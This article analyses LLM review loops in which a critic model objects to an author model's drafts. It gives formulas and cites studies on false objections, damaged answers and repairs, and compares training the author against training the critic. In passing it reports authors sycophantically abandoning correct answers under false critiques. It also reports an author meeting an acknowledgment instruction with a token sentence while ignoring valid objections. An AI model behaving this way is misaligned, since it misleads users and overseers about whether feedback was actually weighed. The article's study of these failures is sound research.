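# Training Authors or Training Critics to Make AI Review Loops Reliable

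## How a review loop works and how it goes wrong

In a review loop, one large language model, the author, writes a solution, a program or a proof, and a second model, the critic, either accepts it or objects in writing. If the critic objects, the author revises. The critic may be a different model or a second call to the same model with different instructions. Developers build these loops because first drafts contain errors and a second reading catches some of them. But critics make mistakes too, and an objection to correct work can lead the author to abandon a right answer. To prevent this, developers can train the author to withstand bad critiques or train the critic to write fewer of them, but it isn't obvious which is better.

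*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) records a clear case of the failure. The task, from a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems called Omni-MATH, was to count the circles through certain points of a triangle. The author, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, correctly answered 17. The critic, a second call to the same model, rejected the solution. It objected that 17 different triples of points need not give 17 different circles, and cited the nine-point circle, which passes through nine notable points of any triangle, as a reason for a smaller count. The objection was plausible but wrong. The author complied and changed its answer to 7.

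### Draft, critique, revision

Tanveer uses a simple review loop. The author writes a draft. The critic sees the problem and the draft, but not the reference answer, and returns a verdict with a written critique. If the verdict is "accept", the draft is final. If it is "reject", the author receives the draft and the critique and writes one revision, which is final without further review, whether or not it is better.

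Truncated drafts may have contributed to the false objections. A provider's rate limit forced Tanveer to show the critics only the last 2,000 characters of each draft, with a note that earlier steps were missing. On long problems, the critics judged the end of an argument without seeing its beginning.

Other loops run for several rounds, which can add many false findings and few real ones. *More Rounds, More Noise*, a 2026 study of repeated review, found that a second round raised the number of findings per reviewed item from 9.3 to 15.2, while the number of real errors among them rose only from 2.64 to 3.03. By the second round the easy errors are gone, but the critic is still instructed to report findings, so it speculates.

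What a critic remembers also affects its judgment. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems in which one critic kept the history of the exchange and another started fresh each time. On one problem, the critic with the history accepted intermediate versions of an incomplete solution at seven iterations, while the fresh critic rejected all of them.

### What can happen to a draft

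A review loop can keep a correct draft, so that the final answer is still correct, or damage it, so that the final answer is wrong. If the draft is wrong, the author can repair it, miscorrect it (replace one wrong answer with another), or leave the wrong answer unchanged.

Tanveer's counts for the same-model critic, over 100 problems, fill in every case. The column for accepted drafts follows by subtraction.

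| | Critic objected | Critic accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct drafts | 18 (15 kept, 3 damaged) | 34 (all kept) | 52 |
| Wrong drafts | 41 (9 repaired, 23 miscorrected, 9 left wrong) | 7 (all left wrong) | 48 |

Base accuracy, the share of first drafts that are correct, was 52%. After review it was 58%: nine repairs less three damaged answers.

Four measures describe how the loop reached this result. The false-objection rate is the share of correct drafts to which the critic objects, 18 of 52, or 35%. Recall is the share of wrong drafts to which it objects, 41 of 48, or 85%. Critic precision is the share of objections raised against wrong drafts, 41 of 59, or 69%. Precision depends on the author as well as the critic, since an author that makes few errors gives the critic few chances to object correctly. Uptake is the share of objections to which the author responds by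 changing its work, 35 of 59, or 59%.

High recall alone doesn't make a critic good, because a critic that rejects every draft has perfect recall. Tanveer gave the same 100 drafts to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It caught 27 of the 48 wrong drafts but objected to only one correct draft, and final accuracy was 64%. With 100 problems, the gap between 58% and 64% could be due to chance.

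Precise critiques don't always change the author's answer, either. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems, with the same model in every role. In one, a dedicated critic sent comments to the author. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The dedicated critic was more precise (0.861 against 0.644), but critiques that an evaluator confirmed as useful changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in that arrangement, against 93.5% in the discussion. The discussion also solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%), though it handled false alarms worse, keeping a correct answer 71% of the time, against 92% with the dedicated critic. Since the model was the same throughout, a good part of whether critiques get used must depend on how a system delivers them and who has to approve the result.

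A single uptake figure combines good changes, made after valid objections, with bad ones, made after false objections, so it helps to measure the two separately. In Tanveer's counts, the author changed its answer after 32 of 41 valid objections (78%) but after only 3 of 18 false ones (17%). This author could already tell the two apart to some degree without special training. Hardening means training an author to widen that gap by keeping correct work when criticism is mistaken while still accepting valid criticism.

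The literature has no settled vocabulary for this, so rates from different papers are often not comparable. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to handle challenges to their answers, classes damage as "sycophancy" and notes that changing an answer helps when the first answer was wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) counts any changed answer as a "detection", so it does not count objections that the author ignores. It counts the rare damaged answers as miscorrections.

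### Damage takes two failures

The correct answer, 17, became 7 only because two things both happened: the critic objected to it and the author gave in. The table shows that the critic also wrongly objected to 17 other correct drafts. On 15 of them, the author returned its original answer, so the objection did no harm. On the other two, as in this case, the author gave in and the answer became wrong.

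Tanveer points out that the low damage count therefore makes the critic look better than it is. If the author had complied with every false objection, those 15 answers would have turned out like the other three, and final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it had with no review.

The damage would have been prevented if the critic had accepted the 17, or if the author had checked the objection about coinciding circles, found that it failed, and kept its count. In this experiment, perfectly fixing either the critic or the author would save the same three answers.

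Either fix can also easily teach the model plain reluctance by accident, when it needs to learn to tell good cases from bad ones. A critic that never objects causes no damage, and neither does an author that never revises, but either one loses the nine repairs and brings the loop back to 52%. Neither fix helps with the largest group of objections in the table, the 23 miscorrections, where the critic was right that something was wrong but the author could not find the right answer.

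Critics in more advanced systems can also reject correct solutions and accept flawed ones. On one open problem, the critic in *ProofCouncil* rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees judged the output correct up to minor revisions. On another, it accepted a solution that the referees rejected because the argument relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not prove.

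### The first loops

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the loop its familiar form. One model, without additional training, wrote a draft, commented on it and revised it for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and comments in view. Across seven tasks, including dialogue, code optimization and writing under constraints, the gains averaged about 20 percentage points. Mathematics scores barely improved, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the model's failure as a critic. It could not tell whether a solution contained an error, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose above five points.

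Later that year Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found the opposite problem. They asked models to find problems in their own answers and then improve the answers. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school word problems after two rounds, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a test of common sense after one. Asking a model to "find problems" suggests there are some, so they also tried a neutral prompt that allowed that the answer might be correct, but GPT-4-Turbo still lost accuracy.

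One of their transcripts is a smaller version of the 17-to-7 case. A man eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5.00, and the question is what he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When asked to review this answer, it again correctly calculated the daily cost as $2.50, but then multiplied by 15, the number of four-packs, instead of 30. It apologized and changed its answer to $37.50.

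Huang and colleagues also ran the loop with the answer key, stopping as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the word problems then rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The answer key served as a critic with a false-objection rate of zero. The researchers concluded that preventing changes to correct answers was crucial to making self-correction work, but they didn't say which role should prevent them.

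The pessimism of 2023 has needed some correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) noticed and fixed them as they continued writing. But this tests recovery from errors, and a model that recovers well can still abandon correct answers under pressure. The models of 2023 are also long out of date. Results for current models are in "Where untrained review loops lose the right answer" and the sections on training.

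### How developers train either role

A critique in a review loop affects one piece of work but doesn't change the model. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so it affects everything the model does afterwards. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of language feedback organized around this distinction. Four training methods recur in work on review loops, and each can be used to train either the author or the critic.

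In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs paired with good outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. A person or a stronger model has to produce the good outputs first. An example for training an author might contain a problem, a correct draft, a false critique, and a reply that explains the critic's mistake and keeps the answer. An example for training a critic would contain a draft and a sound verdict on it.

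Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of outputs to the same input, one better than the other. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score outputs, then trained the language model against those scores. DPO skips the scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In the triangle case, the preferred output would be a reply that defends 17, and the other would be the revision to 7.

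In reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying example replies. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. An author can earn the reward for its revised answer. A developer can reward a critic either when its verdict on the draft is correct or when the author's revised answer is correct. In the second case, the critic's score depends partly on how the author behaves.

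*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for this kind of reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an author answers the same false critique eight times, keeping its correct answer six times (reward 1) and caving twice (reward 0). The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each reply that keeps the answer scores about +0.58 and each reply that caves scores about −1.73. Training then makes caving less likely. If the author keeps its answer in all eight replies, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training an author to resist false critiques this way therefore requires critiques that sometimes persuade it.

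### What each choice requires

Hardening changes the model that does the work, so the developer needs access to that model's weights. Teams that use an author model through a provider often lack this access. The developer also has to repeat the training when a new author model replaces the old one. The hardened author may also resist objections outside the loop, for instance in conversations with a user who is right. However, it should have some protection against any critic, including critics the developer did not choose. The training data has to include wrong drafts with valid critiques as well as correct drafts with false ones, or the author can score well just by refusing to change its drafts.

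Training a critic leaves the author unchanged, and a developer can use the critic with other authors. Similarly, Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars* that reward models, the scoring models that DPO does not use, can serve many tasks once trained, but need costly preference data and tend to overfit. A new author also makes different mistakes and has different styles of correct work, so a false-objection rate measured with one author may not hold for the next. Even a very good critic depends on the author to act on its critiques. In the dedicated-critic arrangement that Yang and colleagues tested, about two thirds of the useful critiques left the next answer unchanged.

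## What arithmetic says about training each role

In Tanveer's experiment, perfecting either role would have saved the same three answers. Real training improves a role only partly and can make something else worse. Five rates are enough to calculate how much a partial improvement would help.

### Final accuracy after one round

Let p be base accuracy, f the false-objection rate and r recall. For the author's responses, let d be the chance that a false objection causes damage and g the chance that a valid objection leads to a repair.

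A share p of the drafts is correct. The critic objects to a fraction f of these, and the author damages a fraction d of the drafts that drew an objection, so the loop loses p·f·d. The other drafts, a share 1 − p, are wrong. The critic objects to a fraction r of them and the author repairs a fraction g of those, so the loop gains (1 − p)·r·g. After one round:

final accuracy = p − p·f·d + (1 − p)·r·g

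The formula necessarily fits Tanveer's counts because its rates are calculated from them. It becomes a prediction when someone changes one rate and assumes the others stay the same.

The repair rate g is itself the product of uptake, the share of valid objections the author acts on, and skill at fixing, the chance that a changed answer is now right. A g of 0.4 could describe an author that acts on 80% of valid objections and fixes half of those, or one that acts on half and fixes 80%. The first author needs to get better at solving problems or receive more informative critiques, while the second needs to act on more of the valid objections.

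Several groups have published this formula or a close variant, mostly for models that revise their own answers. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses the same rates, but without a critic: a revision starts when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) writes the formula in terms of errors, for a program that checks chemical claims against databases. Other papers use only two rates, the share of wrong drafts that end up right (r·g) and the share of correct drafts that end up wrong (f·d). *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits self-correction this way, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the split to any extra model call. A developer can use these two rates to determine whether a loop helps, but not which role to train, because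 each rate combines the critic's behavior with the author's.

### An invented example

Suppose a loop has p = 0.60, f = 0.30, d = 0.5, r = 0.7 and g = 0.4. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The loop damages 9% of all drafts and repairs 11.2%, so accuracy rises from 60% to 62.2%.

The table shows how various changes would affect this loop and a loop with the same rates but a stronger author. The last column gives the break-even point, the base accuracy above which review does net harm.

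| Change | Final accuracy, p = 0.60 | Final accuracy, p = 0.90 | Break-even point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.20% | 79.30% | 65.1% |
| Halve f, or halve d | 66.70% | 86.05% | 78.9% |
| Halve both f and d | 68.95% | 89.43% | 88.2% |
| Raise g to 0.6 | 67.80% | 80.70% | 73.7% |
| Stubborn author (halve d and g) | 61.10% | 84.65% | 65.1% |
| Timid critic (halve f and r) | 61.10% | 84.65% | 65.1% |

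Training the critic to halve f has the same effect as hardening the author to halve d, because the two rates enter the formula only as a product. For the same reason, the second remedy saves less than the first. At p = 0.60, either remedy alone saves 4.5 points, and adding the other saves only 2.25 more.

The two remedies are therefore substitutes for preventing damage. Hardening the author helps most when the critic is bad, and a more careful critic helps most when the author gives in easily. If either f or d is already close to zero, reducing the other prevents almost no further damage.

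With repairs, by contrast, a critic that finds more errors helps more when the author is better at fixing them. At p = 0.60, raising recall from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 3.2 points and raising g from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 5.6, but doing both adds 10.4, more than the sum.

The formula also shows the most that each kind of training can achieve. In the example, eliminating damage would add at most 9 points, whether a developer trains the author or the critic. Perfect recall would add 4.8 points, and an author that repaired every draft after a valid objection would add 16.8.

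### Why stronger authors need better critics

The loop breaks even when p·f·d equals (1 − p)·r·g, or p = r·g / (r·g + f·d). In the example, that is 0.28 / 0.43, or about 65%. With the same rates and a base accuracy of 90%, accuracy falls to 79.3% because there are nine correct drafts to damage for every wrong one to repair.

Reitich expresses this as a multiplier. For the loop to help, the share of wrong drafts it fixes must be more than p / (1 − p) times the share of correct drafts it ruins, where p is the base accuracy. The multiplier is 3 when p is 75% and 19 when p is 95%. At 95%, a loop that ruins more than one correct draft in 19 loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. Liu and Meng (2026) independently derived the same threshold in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*.

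The effect shows up in real data. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on revising their own answers. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its correct answers wrong. Its accuracy still fell because 2,921 of its 3,270 initial answers were correct. The revisions introduced 159 errors and corrected 122.

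Base accuracy can also reverse the choice of what to train. In the example, raising g to 0.6 beats halving the false-objection rate at p = 0.60, but is far worse at p = 0.90 because there is little left to repair. Even halving both f and d at p = 0.90 leaves the loop at 89.4%, below the 90% base accuracy, so the developer would do better to skip review.

The same threshold can be stated in terms of critic precision. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, shows that acting on an objection helps only if precision exceeds d / (d + g), in the notation used here. For the invented loop, that is 56%. The same critic's precision is 61% when base accuracy is 60% but only 21% when base accuracy is 90%. A developer who tests a critic on hard problems and then uses it on easy ones can therefore find that acting on its objections does more harm than good.

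### Stubborn authors and timid critics

Training can make the author less likely to revise, or the critic less likely to object, without making either better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the example, either change halves both the damage the loop does and the repairs it makes, so the net gain falls from 2.2 points with untrained models to 1.1.

At a base accuracy of 90%, though, the same stubbornness looks like progress, because the untrained loop loses 10.7 points there and halving its effect recovers half the loss. But the break-even point hasn't moved, and the author is no better at telling good objections from bad ones. An evaluation with mostly easy tasks can therefore reward mere reluctance. "Training the author alone" and "Training the critic alone" discuss models that training made more reluctant.

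Prompting can also make a model keep more of its correct answers but fix fewer of its wrong ones. Yang et al. (2024) told Llama3-8B to be confident in its answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of correct answers it kept rose from 90.9% to 96.2%, but the share of wrong answers it fixed fell from 29.3% to 14.6%. With these averages, the formula's break-even point rises only from about 76% to 79%. A prompt that encouraged criticism had the opposite effect, raising the share fixed to 48.7% and lowering the share kept to 67.8%. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, similarly found that telling an agent to be stubborn protected correct work only by making it reject valid hints.

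### Which rate limits a loop

Two studies applied this accounting to real systems and reached opposite conclusions about the bottleneck.

Hegde tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on grade-school word problems. A separate detector flagged 540 of its 1,319 answers, of which 473 were wrong. The model then retried the flagged problems, fixing 58 answers and ruining 50, for a net gain of 8. Hegde estimated how much larger the gain would have been with various improvements. If the retries had ruined no correct answers, it would have been 58. A perfectly precise detector would also have prevented that damage, and with the same number of retries the gain would have been 66. But this model's main problem was its low repair rate, only 12.3%. Doubling that rate would also have given a gain of 66, and raising it to 50% would have given 187.

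In the chemistry system that Polat and colleagues built, detecting errors was the bottleneck. Their program's recall ranged from 19% to 94%, depending on the kind of claim. When the program found an error, it gave the model the correct value from a database, and the model fixed 80% to 97% of flagged errors. For molecular formulas, the measured recall and repair rates predicted a final error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%.

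Polat and colleagues then added a second detector for formation energies. It flagged answers when repeated samples disagreed but didn't supply a correct value. Recall rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve, partly because the detector flagged so many correct answers and partly because only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after another attempt. Skill at fixing therefore depends on what the critic provides as well as on the author. This means that training the critic can also help by making its critiques more useful, which the false-objection rate doesn't measure.

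### Several rounds

In the hypothetical loop, a correct draft has an 85% chance of still being correct after one round. If errors introduced during review are never fixed, its chance of still being correct after three rounds is 0.85 cubed, or about 61%.

But an author that makes a correct answer wrong may fix it in a later round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by applying the same rates again each round. With recovery included, the chance that an initially correct draft is correct after three rounds is about 72%, rather than 61%.

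In their model, accuracy converges to the break-even point, no matter how good the first drafts were. That point is 65% in the invented loop, where an author that starts at 60% reaches 64.2% after three rounds and one that starts at 90% falls to 69.7%. In tests of up to five rounds with eight models, the predicted curves fit the measured ones closely. Those models saw only their latest answer each time, so a loop that keeps the whole history could behave differently.

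Formal models of debate start from other assumptions. In the model in *Debate or Vote* (2025), several agents update their beliefs after seeing one another's answers. The paper proves that if an agent's neighbors are on average as likely to favor the right answer as the agent is, the agent's expected belief in that answer stays the same from round to round. In the terms used here, repairs and damage cancel at every level of accuracy, whereas with fixed rates they cancel only at the break-even point. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to this model and proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if training makes those critiques lean toward the truth. The theorem assumes that training has this effect on the critiques, so experiments are needed to test whether it does.

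### Where the assumptions can fail

The most doubtful assumption is that the rates are independent. Halving f reduces the damage by 4.5 points in the example only if the objections that disappear are as persuasive as the ones that remain. Suppose half of the critic's false objections always fool the author and the other half never do, which also gives d = 0.5. If training removes only the objections that never fool the author, f falls to 0.15 but d rises to 1, and the damage stays at 9%. If it removes only the ones that always do, the damage disappears. The same reduction in false objections can therefore reduce the damage by anywhere from 0 to 9 points. Hardening has a similar problem, since an author may learn to dismiss weak critiques that it would mostly have ignored anyway.

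The formula also treats all drafts as equally difficult. If half of the correct drafts are never at risk and the other half have a 30% chance of damage each round, the average is still 15%, but if damage is permanent, 67% survive three rounds instead of 61%. Difficulty matters more when rates from one set of tasks are used to predict accuracy on another. Reitich tested this on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, where one model saw another's worked solution before answering. Average rates predicted final accuracy to within 0.8 points when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the mix shifted to a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level cut it to about 3.8.

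Difficulty may also change as authors improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. In its sample, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors were more often in the setup or logic. If this holds generally, g falls as p rises, and the table's figures for p = 0.90 are too optimistic.

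Finally, author and critic may share blind spots, especially if they are the same model. The critic then misses the errors the author tends to make, and the author accepts the critic's mistakes. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) models this as a hidden flaw common to every evaluation. Under that assumption, repeated self-critique can make a model more confident without providing independent evidence that its answer is right. Recall measured in the first round would overstate recall in later rounds, because the remaining errors are the ones this critic can't detect.

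Adding independent critics can lower final accuracy. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) extends this arithmetic to several critics, each with its own recall and false-objection rate. Suppose the invented loop had three independent critics and the author responded whenever at least one objected, with d and g unchanged. Recall would rise to 97%, but the false-objection rate would rise to 66%, and final accuracy would fall to 55.9%, below the 60% of the unreviewed drafts.

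### What to measure before choosing

Accuracy before and after review doesn't show how many answers the review fixed and how many it ruined, and the choice of training depends on those counts. Reitich illustrates this with the results of Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of review. The review may have ruined eight answers and fixed none, or ruined 17 and fixed all nine that were wrong.

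For each task, a developer needs to record whether the draft was correct, whether the critic objected, whether the author changed its answer, and whether the final answer was correct. The developer can calculate every rate in the formula from these four facts, including how g splits into uptake and skill. The tasks should resemble the ones the loop will handle in use, especially in difficulty.

Unreadable answers need separate treatment because if a grading program can't find an answer in the draft but finds one in the revision, it records a repair even when the author's reasoning hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues examined 12 combinations of model and task in which unreadable answers were common, and found that these formatting effects outweighed real changes of answer.

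Changing one role can shift the other's rates, so the developer should also measure a trained critic with the author it will serve, and a hardened author with its intended critic. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of models that edit code for drawings, found that the same critic could help one author and hinder another. It recommends measuring a critic's verdicts and its guidance separately, since a critic that judges finished work well can still give poor advice on improving it.

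The developer must also decide how bad damage is compared with a missed repair. Zhang and Bui both include a weight for this in their formulas. If ruining a correct answer is twice as bad as fixing a wrong one is good, the untrained loop in the example is no longer worth running at p = 0.60, since the 18 points of weighted damage exceed the 11.2 points of repairs.

With these measurements, the developer can compare the accuracy lost to damage, p·f·d, with the accuracy lost to failed repairs, (1 − p)·r·(1 − g), and to missed errors, (1 − p)·(1 − r). If damage is the largest loss, the role to train is the one whose rate will fall by the greater proportion without lowering r or g. If failed repairs are the largest, the author needs to get better at fixing errors or the critic needs to write more useful critiques. Hardening the author or reducing false objections won't help much in that case.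 If missed errors are the largest, the critic needs higher recall, but this will help little if the author can't fix the errors the critic finds.

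## Where untrained review loops lose the right answer

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 traced answers through review loops in which neither model had been trained for its role. They show how much accuracy these loops lose by changing correct answers to wrong ones, missing errors, or failing to fix the errors they find, and therefore where training could help. The studies disagree about which stage causes the losses, partly because they used different loops and counted different things.

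### One author, three critics

In the experiment that produced the 17-to-7 case, Tanveer changed only the critic. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the author, wrote one draft for each of 100 olympiad problems, and three critics judged the same drafts, so luck in the drafting can't explain the differences between the critics. The critics were Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that could solve almost none of the problems.

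The table shows what happened to the 52 correct and 48 wrong drafts. A failed repair is a wrong draft that stayed wrong after an objection, whether or not the author changed it.

| Critic | False objections | Damaged answers | Repairs | Failed repairs | Missed errors | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash-Lite (same model as author) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 3 | 9 | 32 | 7 | 58% |
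| gpt-oss-20b | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 46 | 52% |

The loop with gpt-oss-20b finished six points ahead of the loop with Flash-Lite. Half of that gap came from ruining no correct answers instead of three, and half came from fixing 12 wrong answers instead of nine. An author that never gave up a correct answer would therefore have raised the Flash-Lite loop's score only to 61%, and so would a critic that made the same valid objections and no false ones.

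gpt-oss-20b's critiques led to more repairs than Flash-Lite's, even though it objected to fewer wrong drafts (27, compared with 41). The author acted on 89% of gpt-oss-20b's valid objections and 78% of Flash-Lite's. After gpt-oss-20b's critiques, 12 of 24 changed answers were right, compared with 9 of 35 after Flash-Lite's. This suggests that gpt-oss-20b wrote more helpful critiques, though with so few cases a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The drafts that only Flash-Lite flagged may also have been harder to fix.

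The difference in false objections is much more certain. Flash-Lite objected to 17 correct drafts that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened. However, a provider's rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. Tanveer points out that this understates the critic's recall, but it could also hide some false objections.

If the author had accepted every false objection, the Flash-Lite loop would have finished at 43%. The gpt-oss-20b loop would have lost only one answer and finished at 63%, so the gap between the critics would have been 20 points instead of six. A developer who compares critics using an author that resists false objections will therefore underestimate how much the choice of critic matters for a more compliant author.

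It isn't clear why the author kept 15 of the 18 correct answers after Flash-Lite's false objections. It may have examined the objections and found them wrong. It may also have solved the problems again without weighing the objections, which would often lead to the same answers because the drafts were already correct.

Some of Flash-Lite's bad critiques sounded authoritative. On a chessboard problem whose answer is 38, it asserted without justification a general formula for placing bishops that gives 42. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite mistake when it approved a solution that gave 6 where the answer was 133, and it restated the faulty argument in polished language. It objected to only two drafts, and the author changed neither, so its reviews doubled the number of tokens used without improving any answers.

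Across the 100 problems, review by gpt-oss-20b fixed 12 answers and ruined none, which would rarely happen by chance alone (p = 0.0005). Chance could explain Flash-Lite's gain from reviewing its own work (p = 0.146) and the difference between 58% and 64% (p = 0.238). Tanveer tested only one model from each developer, so the experiment can't show why gpt-oss-20b was the better critic. It may be better at mathematics than Flash-Lite, or a critic from another developer may not share the author model's blind spots.

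### When the author ignores valid objections

Tanveer's author acted on most valid objections, but the author in the pipeline that Yang and colleagues tested acted on only a third. In that pipeline, a planner outlined an approach, an author produced a candidate answer, and a dedicated critic approved it or sent it back. Yang and colleagues compared it with the discussion among three peers, using gpt-oss-120b for every role in both. The peers raised less precise objections but solved 89.2% of the problems, while the pipeline solved 85.2%.

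The next table sets these two arrangements beside Tanveer's loops. "Acted on" means that the next answer differed from the one the critic rejected.

| Loop | Valid objections acted on | Valid objections that led to a repair | False objections acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanveer, Flash-Lite as critic | 78% | 22% | 17% |
| Tanveer, gpt-oss-20b as critic | 89% | 44% | 0 of 1 |
| Yang and colleagues, pipeline | 33.6% | 5.1% | 19.9% |
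| Yang and colleagues, discussion | 93.5% | 28.6% | 64.8% |

A valid objection was 5.6 times as likely to lead to a repair in the discussion as in the pipeline. Yang and colleagues emphasize uptake, or how often valid objections were acted on, which accounts for a factor of 2.8. The other factor of two comes from skill at fixing errors, since 31% of changed answers were right in the discussion, compared with 15% in the pipeline. If the pipeline's author had matched the discussion's uptake without getting better at fixing errors, the pipeline's repair rate would have risen from 5% to only about 14%.

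The peers could offer better replacements because each had worked on the problem, whereas a lone author has no second answer to draw on. One task asked which numbers can remain after repeatedly pairing up the numbers from 1 to 1,024 and replacing each pair with its difference. The first shared candidate was the even numbers from 0 to 1,024. In an opening poll, one peer had already given the correct set, which stops at 1,022. It proposed that set as a correction, and the group adopted it.

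A valid objection can also come with bad advice. Yang and colleagues call a critique useful whenever the candidate it rejects is wrong, regardless of what it recommends instead. In one of their examples, the task was to find the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded. The author answered 1. The critic correctly objected that slightly larger values also work, and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹). The pipeline still submitted 1 and failed, but accepting the critic's value would have failed too, because the right answer was 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is slightly larger.

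The pipeline's author had little need for training to resist objections. It already kept its answer after 80% of false objections. Its larger fault was that it also kept its answer after two thirds of valid ones, and more resistance would make that worse. In the discussion, by contrast, more than a third of the objections were false, the answer changed after most of them, and 29% of them ended with a wrong candidate replacing a correct one. Either a more careful critic or a more resistant author could have preserved some of those correct answers.

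Yang and colleagues tried two changes to how the pipeline delivered critiques. The first required the author to begin its reply with a sentence acknowledging the critic's point. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and uptake of valid objections fell from 33.6% to 17.5% (20% according to the paper's appendix). The author could satisfy the instruction by writing that sentence without changing its answer.

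The second change placed the critique beside the current candidate in the author's main context, instead of in a separate advice field. Accuracy rose to 86.3%, but uptake was again lower than in the original pipeline, at 23% to 25%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the new version solved or simplified some problems before the stage where uptake was measured. They may be right, but accuracy still rose while uptake fell, so uptake alone can't determine accuracy.

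A version of the pipeline that ran for more rounds before submitting an answer also reached 86.3%. The extra rounds made the author more accurate overall, but the share of false objections that ended in damage rose from 8% to 18%, so they also made it less resistant to bad criticism.

The discussion differed from the pipeline in much more than how critiques were delivered. It used three solvers, a different memory and about one and a half times as many tokens, and it seems to have started from better candidates. Within each attempt, the discussion repaired 25.7% of wrong candidates and ruined 6.5% of correct ones, while the pipeline repaired 11.0% and ruined 3.5%. Yet the net gains from review were similar, at 6.7 points for the discussion and 5.8 for the pipeline. These rates and gains are consistent only if about 41% of the discussion's initial candidates were wrong, compared with about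 64% of the pipeline's. The figures include retries on problems that the same system had already failed, which probably exaggerates the difference, but part of the discussion's lead must have existed before any critique.

Both arrangements could also submit up to three answers per problem, and after a failure an evaluator that knew the right answer gave a hint. A single copy of the model with no critic solved 56.8% of the problems in one attempt without hints, and 78.8% in three attempts with the same kind of hints. Most of the improvement over a single draft therefore came from retrying with the evaluator's help, and a smaller part came from critics.

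The ranking also depended on the model. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 835 problems with Google's Gemma 3 27B in the acting roles. The pipeline again took up a far smaller share of valid objections than the discussion did (9% against 74%), but this time it solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%). The discussion also did worse than one copy of Gemma with retries and no critic, which solved 60.5%.

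### What happens to changed answers

Changing answers more often helps authors only if the changes are good. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, Nilayam and colleagues found that between 53% and 94% of changed answers ended up wrong. In eight of the combinations, three copies of a model debated for five rounds, and in the other six, one model reviewed its own answer once. None had a dedicated critic.

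They call this failure "detection without correction", meaning that models notice errors but can't fix them. But they count any changed answer as a detection, even when a model recalculates for no particular reason and makes a mistake. The 53% to 94% range therefore can't show whether models are good at noticing errors.

The description also depends on damage being rare, and Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer. Their own accuracy figures make this hard to believe. When Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, reviewed its own answers to grade-school word problems, its accuracy fell by ten points. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, so correct answers must have become wrong or unreadable.

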